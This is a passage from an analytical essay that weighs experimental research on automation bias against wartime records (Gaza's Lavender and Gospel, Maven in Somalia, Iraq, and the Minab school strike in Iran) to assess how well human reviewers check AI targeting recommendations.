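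In each round the cadet gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. Like the cadets, these civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

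The main results cover only the easier trials, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and civilians in 9.0 percent. The researchers counted algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

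The figures for automation bias understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the easy rounds with advice from the algorithm, and in about half of those the advice was right. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The rates in that model, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, are better estimates of how often a reviewer follows a wrong label.

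The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds, of which 44 percent came with advice from the algorithm and half were easy. That makes about 519 easy rounds with algorithmic advice, and the published table has 516. The table therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. Because the researchers defined following the advice as switching to it, they appear to have counted cadets as averse to algorithms even when they identified an aircraft correctly, learned that the algorithm agreed, and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The 44 percent aversion rate doesn't show that cadets rejected nearly half of the good corrections they received, and it gives little support to the paper's conclusion that aversion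 was much more common than automation bias.

The same problem affects the 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures, but in the other direction. They include rounds in which the person was already wrong and the wrong advice agreed, so there was no correct answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance. If they did about as well in the easy rounds, cadets abandoned a correct answer in roughly 11 percent of the cases in which the algorithm wrongly contradicted it, and civilians in roughly 35 percent. The estimate is crude because the time limits may have lowered the scores, but it makes the cadets look even better compared with the civilians.

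Working analysts may not do as well as the cadets. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test how people perform when bored or exhausted. The only stake was a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the marks for a course, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not detect failures to act without an alert. The civilians answered three years before the cadets, when people had less experience of AI tools.

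It's also unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who would be misled. The cadets may simply have been more reluctant to change their minds, since they switched about as rarely for a human analyst (6.1 percent of the time) as for the algorithm (6.5 percent).

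### Does experience with AI help?

The civilians came from a larger experiment in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which included about 9,000 adults in the nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after 20 percent of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners know enough to feel they understand AI but not enough to recognize its limits.

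The curve is suggestive, but it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the experts at the top may have had better judgment or may just have been more stubborn. There were also few of them, since three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9. Even so, a unit that gives its reviewers a short introduction to AI should not assume that they will check AI output more carefully, since they might rely on it more.

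### When people cannot check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds. A symbol marked each image as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had been. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

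The robot had no information. After introducing itself as fallible, it agreed or disagreed at random with equal probability. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent initially to 53.8 percent after a disagreement. Because there were only two possible answers and participants were usually right at first, the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. Participants who ignored it would have kept their original accuracy.

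A second experiment, online with 423 people, produced worse results. Participants reversed 67.3 percent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference: people reversed 67.9 percent of the time with a humanlike robot and 65.1 percent with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. In both experiments, people were somewhat more willing to change an identification from enemy to civilian than from civilian to enemy, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

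The participants had some reason to change their answers. They were relying on memory of a briefly shown image, they could not look at the symbol again, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds. Those who reversed their answer had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept it. Online participants also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and deferring to it would have been reasonable if that had been true.

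Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats. An analyst can usually replay the footage of the truck or ask for another sensor. But some people who approve strikes are in a position more like the participants'. Even a conscientious commander has little to check the software's recommendation against after receiving a short brief instead of the video. The West Point figures may be a fair guide to how well an analyst does with a clear picture and a few seconds to study it, while Holbrook's may be a fair guide to how well an approver does with neither.

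### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

In the largest experiment with military personnel, participants trusted the machine less than they trusted other people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment, apparently about the same study, say participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

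This is important evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to software. The participants knew the military setting, and they became more cautious about the machine when more civilians were at risk. But comparing responses to an officer and to software can't show whether people approved the right strikes. Someone might approve 80 percent of the strikes recommended by an officer and 70 percent of those recommended by software when only half of either deserved approval. That person would be more cautious with the software than with the officer, but would still approve far too many of its recommendations.

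Volunteers in an experiment may also be more careful than a reviewer on the two-hundredth flag of a shift. The Carnegie Endowment researchers describe their work as a single study with clear limitations. Other work with serving officers is mostly about attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, for example, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions, but their answers don't show how well they would check its output.

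Advice can also influence people on questions that have no agreed answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American cadets work for three months with a robot or human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48 percent changed their position, with nearly identical rates for the robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their position changed it again.

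Some participants might have changed their answers just because they were asked again, since the study had no control group without advice. Still, the result is relevant to a commander deciding whether expected civilian harm is excessive, because a recommendation can affect that judgment even if everyone agrees about what is in the truck.

### Why checking gets worse

People may check less when they have an automated aid. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task that required watching gauges and responding to certain events, some with an automated aid that prompted them. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3 percent of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it roughly two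 thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were reliable.

For a drone unit, the missed events may be the more worrying part of this result. An analyst watching raw video might notice a truck under a camouflage net, but once software draws boxes around vehicles, the same analyst may look mainly at the boxes. The detector would then make the analyst less likely to notice what it missed.

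People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a machine aid. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there.

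A detector partly solves this problem. In the invented highway example, the reviewer sees military vehicles much more often than someone watching all the footage would. But if the detector becomes very accurate, its mistakes become the rare items. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct flags in a row may be poorly prepared to notice that the next flagged vehicle is a bus.

This fits David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's review of research on automation bias. As Kahn and colleagues report, the review found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more accurate aid can still be safer overall. Suppose a detector's flags are wrong 20 percent of the time and reviewers catch 70 percent of the mistakes. Wrong flags that get past review then make up 6 percent of all flags. If a better detector is wrong only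 1 percent of the time and its complacent reviewers catch just 20 percent of the mistakes, that figure falls to 0.8 percent. The better detector is much safer, but nearly all of the safety comes from the machine's accuracy. A supplier who cites both that accuracy and the human review is then counting a second safeguard that adds very little protection.

That comparison assumes the detector stays accurate. If the unit moves from desert to jungle and 20 percent of the detector's flags are wrong again, reviewers who still catch only 20 percent of the mistakes will miss wrong flags that make up 16 percent of all flags. They may take some time to notice that the detector has become less accurate.

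Working with a faulty aid can also change people's judgment after they stop using it. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased system kept making its characteristic errors without it. In one experiment, the errors did not decline when the assistance ended, which suggests that participants had learned the system's way of classifying. If the same thing happens to analysts, a second reviewer who has spent a year using the same detector as the first is less independent than one who has not, even if the two reviewers never talk.

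### Are people and machines better together?

A reviewer who makes mistakes can still improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions, while the combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI alone, and to worsen the result when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times.

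By that pattern, human review would have been worthwhile in the tests Bloomberg reported in 2024, in which analysts did better than Maven. If detectors become better than analysts at recognizing vehicles, human review may become harder to justify on accuracy alone. A person may still be needed to notice details missing from the label, such as the sacks of flour.

Comparing a person and machine working together with the better of the two alone is a somewhat unfair test of military use. An army with more footage than analysts can't have people examine everything, so the best human performance isn't always available. The realistic options are often machine flags that people review, flags that nobody reviews, or footage that nobody watches. Human review can improve on the other two even if it doesn't match what a rested expert could do with each picture.

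### Do oversight policies ask too much?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, has made the broadest case against relying on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that required or encouraged people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that such policies assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and override it for good reasons, which they mostly cannot do. In his view, the policies fail to protect anyone, make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and shift the blame for errors to the people overseeing them. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

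Parts of this apply to the promise that "a human reviews every flag", which reassures people whether or not anyone has measured how many errors the reviewers catch. If the strike on the truck turns out to be a mistake, the analyst who clicked "accept" is easier to blame than the officer who set the threshold or decided that 24 seconds was enough.

The West Point results count against the general claim that people are unable to check machine advice. Cadets who could see the aircraft resisted wrong advice most of the time, even though it came with an assurance of extensive testing in about half of the rounds. People also catch more mistakes in some conditions than in others, which a fixed inability would not explain. But the results support Green's proposal about evidence, because if performance depends so heavily on the task, success in an experiment does not show that review works in a particular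 unit.

People can also do harm by rejecting machine advice that is correct. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a signal consistent with a civilian flight, while some of the crew reported that it was descending and had sent a military signal. People, not the computer, then decided what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues may overstate the case when they say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. On either account, the ship's own system held information that should have made the crew doubt they were facing an attack.

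In 2003, people's over-reliance on a machine contributed to two accidents involving the Patriot air defense system, which killed three British and American airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. An instruction to trust their own judgment over the machine might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have made things worse for the Vincennes crew. The Patriot case also shows that over-reliance can be a matter of policy, because an operator with no personal bias toward the machine may be following a procedure that relies too heavily on it.

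### What the remedies achieve

A popular remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The West Point cadets and Holbrook's participants all did this, yet Holbrook's participants still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. A first judgment seems to offer little protection when people have no confidence in it. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so neither shows how much the remedy helped.

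Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ways of presenting AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a task about making meals healthier. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately received a suggestion and an explanation, though they still followed some. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Holbrook and colleagues recommend trying such designs in life-or-death decisions, where they might work less well because the stakes and time pressure are so different.

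Explanations have more mixed results. In the Israeli experiments they reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Reducing aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations were good, because reluctance to follow bad ones can protect people. The kind of explanation probably matters. A commenter on Schneier on Security who had looked at the paper describes the explanation as three points of source data, which sounds more like evidence than an account of how the algorithm works. A reviewer can compare a radar track or an intercepted message with other information, but can do little with a statement that the truck's shape strongly influenced the model's output.

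In other studies, explanations have not reliably helped. Vaccaro and her colleagues found that neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence had a clear average effect on performance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Misplaced trust is a particular concern with language models, which can justify a wrong target as fluently as a right one. The aircraft experiment tested only a bare label and a line about the adviser's training.

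Telling people how thoroughly an adviser has been tested can change how they respond to its advice. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The rates for civilians were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The cadets' response was sensible, and it is the study's best evidence that they were weighing the advice instead of ignoring it. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If a supplier exaggerates how well it has tested the truck detector, careful reviewers may adjust their behavior the most.

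Training appears to have the largest effect, if it explains why cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. A more direct test found a smaller benefit. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and her colleagues reported that people taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but still overlooked events when the aid gave no alert. Two-person crews did no better than individuals on either kind of error. A course on automation bias might therefore help analysts reject a bus that the detector wrongly flagged, but there is little reason to expect it to help them find a truck that the detector missed.

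## Judging review by the wartime record: Gaza, Somalia and Iran

The wartime record can show something about the conditions reviewers worked in: how long they had, what they could see beyond the machine's output, whether they could refuse, and whether anyone counted the errors. It can't give an error rate for reviewers because, unlike researchers running an experiment, people in a war may not find out which advice was wrong for months, if ever.

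The evidence varies in quality. Official statements commit a government to a position, but they usually describe the review procedure rather than what happened in a particular case. Named witnesses risk their reputations. Unnamed witnesses often know the most, since they include people who did the reviewing, but outsiders can't tell how typical their experiences were. The remaining evidence is inferred, for example from counts of strikes and deaths.

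### Lavender and the Gospel

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, the Israeli military used two decision-support systems to find targets. The Gospel goes through surveillance data and recommends targets, mostly buildings, to an analyst who decides whether to pass them on. According to officers who used Lavender, it produced a list of Palestinian men it had linked to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

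The Gospel was meant to end a shortage of targets. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the directorate using it produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, compared with 50 a year in Gaza before that. NPR reported that only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel, so Kohavi's figure probably covers the directorate's whole output. By early November 2023, the directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets in the new war. These official figures measure output and don't show how long an analyst spent on any target.

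After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. Rejected items are an army's best examples of false alarms, so discarding them lost the military much of the long-term value of its review. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

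### Twenty seconds

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They spoke to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call*, which published their accounts in April 2024 and shared them with the *Guardian*. The officers said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 men. The military had checked a sample of the names, found about 90 percent of them correct, and approved the list for wide use.

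One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to *+972*, reviewers used that time mainly to check that the target was a man.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were not militants. Officers told *+972* that the errors included police and civil defense workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name. Checking that each target was male, even if done perfectly, would catch almost none of these errors, because nearly everyone on the list was a man. It might catch a case in which a woman was now using a militant's old phone, but the list would still be about 90 percent correct.

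The number of targets doesn't explain why the check was so short. Checking 60 targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, while an officer with an eight-hour shift could have spent eight minutes on each. Either he spent the rest of the day on other work, perhaps including other checks on the same people, or his superiors didn't think checking identity deserved more time. Another officer's account supports the second explanation. He said nobody wants to invest manpower and time in a junior militant, and that "you're willing to take the margin of error of using artificial intelligence".

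The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that military directives require analysts to examine independently whether each target meets the legal definition. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may have been breaking those rules, or his unit may have read them loosely. The military did not publish review times or the share of names that analysts rejected, either of which would have answered the officers' claims better than a statement of the rules.

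The *Washington Post* gave a somewhat different account in December 2024, also mostly from unnamed sources, in which there was a real check beyond the machine's output. It reported that the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a prediction from Lavender, but reduced this to one when the war began. It also reported that in some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all.

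Some researchers dispute the claim that human review of Lavender's targets took only seconds, and there is some evidence for their view. The officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", which could mean one step in a longer process or that period of the war. The *Guardian* also reported that each target's file included an estimate of how many civilians a strike would probably kill, so somebody had done further work on it. But a second officer who estimates civilian deaths takes the first officer's identification as given. The chance of catching a misidentified man therefore depends on how long someone spent checking whether he was a militant, not on how long the whole process took.

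Officers described strong pressure to produce more targets, but nothing in the testimony suggests that they were unable to reject a name. The military counted errors once, in the sample it took before approving the list. According to *+972*, it stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior suspects, though such checks had been routine in earlier wars. Without them, it had no way to know whether the error rate was still 10 percent after it changed the threshold or moved to a different part of Gaza.

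### Errors that commanders accepted

The 10 percent error rate came from the software and its data, but commanders decided to attack people from a list with that error rate and decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Officers told *+972* that early in the war, the military permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 in a strike on a senior militant commander. The military replied that it strikes only military targets and follows the rule on proportionality.

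Two of the officers said the military typically attacked junior militants with unguided bombs, which destroyed entire homes, because it did not want to use expensive bombs on unimportant people. An Israeli official told *+972* that a program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked suspects until they got home, where they were easier to hit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army attacks 100 men on such a list in their homes. Ten of them are not militants, and each strike kills five civilians besides the target, so 510 civilians die. If reviewers had caught all ten errors, the army would have carried out 90 strikes and killed 450 civilians. Perfect review of identity would have prevented 60 of the 510 deaths. The other 450 would have resulted from the decisions to strike people at home, to use those bombs, and to accept that many deaths.

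Attributing Gaza's whole death toll to AI, as critics sometimes do, ignores these decisions, and so does the defenders' occasional reply that the software was 90 percent accurate. The software did matter indirectly, because a list of 37,000 men gives an army many more homes to bomb than a list of a few hundred senior militants.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, when the military installed it at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. In November 2026, Shabibi compared the two years before that with the two years after, using records kept by Airwars, the group that published the analysis jointly with *The Intercept*. These are the figures as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), with deaths per strike calculated from them:

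| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise came from the number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher tempo accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 or so reflect deadlier strikes. But one in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers that small, the apparent rise in deadliness could easily be due to chance.

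Changes in policy could explain both parts of the rise, because looser rules permit more strikes and riskier ones. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used contractors more.

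The timing supports this explanation. Airwars counted 19 strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse. If Shabibi's count uses the same definitions, nearly all of the other 45 or so of the 64 "before" strikes must have taken place in 2017. The number of strikes per year had therefore more than doubled before Maven arrived, and it then rose again to an average of about 76. The rules had already begun to change under President Obama, who in 2016 allowed strikes to protect American and African troops even when the target posed no immediate threat to an American.

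Later years show the same pattern. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 in Biden's four years, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Maven spread through the American military under Biden, yet strikes in Somalia fell by three quarters. In 2025, Hegseth removed a requirement for the White House to approve strikes outside declared war zones, and the year's total reached 124, almost twice the previous record. A spokeswoman for US Africa Command confirmed that the directive was connected to the increase, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). No comparable official statement links the increase to Maven.

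Maven may still have contributed to the rise in strikes. The project's goals included finding more targets and speeding up attacks, and Shabibi thinks the rise is consistent with them. Software that finds more targets and rules that permit more strikes would reinforce each other. The looser rules already applied in the months just before and just after December 2017, so comparing those months would come closest to isolating Maven's effect. Even that comparison might be inconclusive, because the numbers would be smaller still and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

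His narrower claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, is stronger. Supporters of the technology predicted fewer mistakes, and Palantir told him that its "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. A large improvement would probably have led to fewer deaths per strike, unless the looser rules offset it.

### What reviewers in Somalia had to go on

Nobody who reviewed Maven's flags in Somalia seems to have described the work publicly, so nobody outside the military can say how long a reviewer had to check each flag. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson on the record that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson wrote that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high", presumably meaning risks to the Americans.

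The accuracy of the first Maven models sometimes fell below 10 percent in unfamiliar terrain, according to her book. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because the models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage filmed there. If it did, a reviewer would have needed good independent information to tell correct flags from false ones. Such information was scarce. The Nation's *Death From Above* quotes an unnamed senior Somali security official as saying that there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes".

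Even with live video, reviewers could sometimes see too little to avoid mistakes. In April 2018, for example, Americans attacked a vehicle in rural Somalia and killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter. According to Sahan Journal, the Americans misread what they saw and never knew how many people they had killed. The Pentagon doubted that anyone would ever identify the victims, but seven members of their family later spoke to *The Intercept*. The strike took place four months after Maven's arrival, but there is no public evidence that Maven was involved.

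An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces had killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the military had confirmed five deaths. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars relies on local news, social media, photographs, official statements and leaked or released military documents. Some local reports may be wrong or come from people sympathetic to al-Shabaab, the militant group the United States is fighting. But the low end of Airwars' range is 18 times the official count.

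The military's own reviews explain some of the gap. After a strike in August 2018, Africa Command announced that it had killed four terrorists and no civilians, and its internal assessment dismissed the allegations of civilian deaths as "non-credible". Amnesty International interviewed seven people about the same strike, including witnesses and people who had seen the bodies, according to The Intercept (2019). The command has not shared these assessments since 2025. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that its announcements now contain no casualty estimates. The public has no official figures that could show whether Maven's reviewers are making more or fewer mistakes than they used to.

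Official counts of civilian deaths can improve when reporting is mandatory. In August 2026, in a report ordered by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

### Did AI help choose this target?

A strike in Iraq shows how hard it can be to find out whether software played any part in an attack. On February 2, 2024, American forces struck dozens of sites in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student. The United States first said in late 2024 that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. In July 2025, it confirmed one death, and an Air Force general sent the family a letter of condolence, as Newswav's *AI, a dead student,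 and US airstrikes* recounts.

A few weeks after the strike, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that "we've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats". She later called Maven "exceptionally critical to our function". The date of the strike and Moore's remarks suggest that Maven may have helped find the site. That is an inference, and a military spokesperson contradicted it, telling Airwars and the *Independent* that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process".

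The official statement is the better evidence for this strike, because it addresses the strike directly, while Moore was speaking about the campaign. But the phrase "no indication" is weak, because if a target folder doesn't record that a nomination began with a software flag, an investigator may find no indication of AI whether or not anyone used it. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, said in The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. If it doesn't know, it can't learn whether its reviewers are catching the software's mistakes.

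### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters, puts the number of American strikes in Iran at 13,500 and states that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the targets, or only that it showed them on a map.

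A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each target may have had more than 86 seconds of review because many people can review targets at the same time. If 50 teams had shared the work that day, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners can also choose and check targets long before the first aircraft takes off. Much of the opening list for a war with Iran had probably been in American databases for years.

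The Pentagon has published none of the figures an outsider would need to work out a review time: the number of reviewers, the hours they spent on the list, and the number of targets they considered, including the ones they rejected.

Unnamed people familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing a proposed target list from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. That work included assessing whether each target fitted the operation's objectives, but it may not have included checking what each building was. The same people said that the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalize targets, so the pace did reduce review time, though outsiders cannot say by how much.

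During the campaign, an American admiral stated the military's public position that humans always make the final decision to engage a target. No published evidence contradicts this, including the evidence from the worst mistake of the war.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports gave the highest death tolls. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* cites an early March figure of more than 175 students and staff killed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 dead, according to UN and Iranian officials.

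In April, the local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. These later figures are probably more accurate, since the prosecutor's is itemized and Bloomberg's is similar.

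The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and was less than 100 yards from a Guard Corps naval base. American databases still listed the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images showed a wall and separate entrances by about 2017, and painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground in 2018.

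The *New York Times* found that targeting staff had used images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. But an image from 2019 should have shown the wall and the pitch. Perhaps the military's images were older than reported, or too coarse or tightly cropped to show that the building had become a school.

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed but recorded this in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the database. The site had therefore been through several human reviews by February 2026. The later reviewers probably saw the same database entry, so their checks were not independent. The one reviewer who had examined the site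 itself could not correct the entry that planners would use.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg named other failures. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians are and suggest safer ways to attack. No member of those teams reviewed the site, so the people most likely to object to the target had no chance to refuse it.

They also said that some of Central Command's staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 inputs, and had expected it to detect old or conflicting intelligence. This is automation bias, and it reverses the usual promise that people will check the software's output. According to Zee News, Palantir replied that maintaining the data and finding flaws in the intelligence were not its job, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Some staff were therefore relying on the software for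 checks that Palantir expected the Pentagon to do.

### What is known about AI's part in the strike

It is fairly well established that planners used Maven in the campaign, that the targeting database was wrong about the school, and that the missile was American. Weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The claim that some staff expected too much of Maven is less certain, because it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. But Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, and Palantir's reaction supports their account. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed", according to a person quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The same person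 said the tools had already found some anomalies.

There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned, that a vision model mistook the school for a barracks, or that the software proposed the school as a target. It may have ranked or displayed a target that a person had entered into the database many years earlier. It is also unknown whether Maven had access to the analyst's 2019 note. If it did, a better search could have found the warning, but if the note was in a system Maven couldn't access, no improvement to the model would have helped.

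The evidence therefore neither shows that AI was to blame for the strike nor rules it out. If Maven let planners process a list in minutes, it also removed hours in which someone might have looked at a current satellite image. It is unknown whether anyone would have done so, and previous reviewers did not correct the entry even though they had years to do it.

The error has at least had several investigations. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The Pentagon's inquiry began in March. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited officials who said that the report had been nearly complete for months, although the Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was still under way. The House and Senate defense bills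 both contain provisions to force the report's release. Until the report is released, the best account of how review failed at Minab comes from anonymous sources.

### Kabul, without the software

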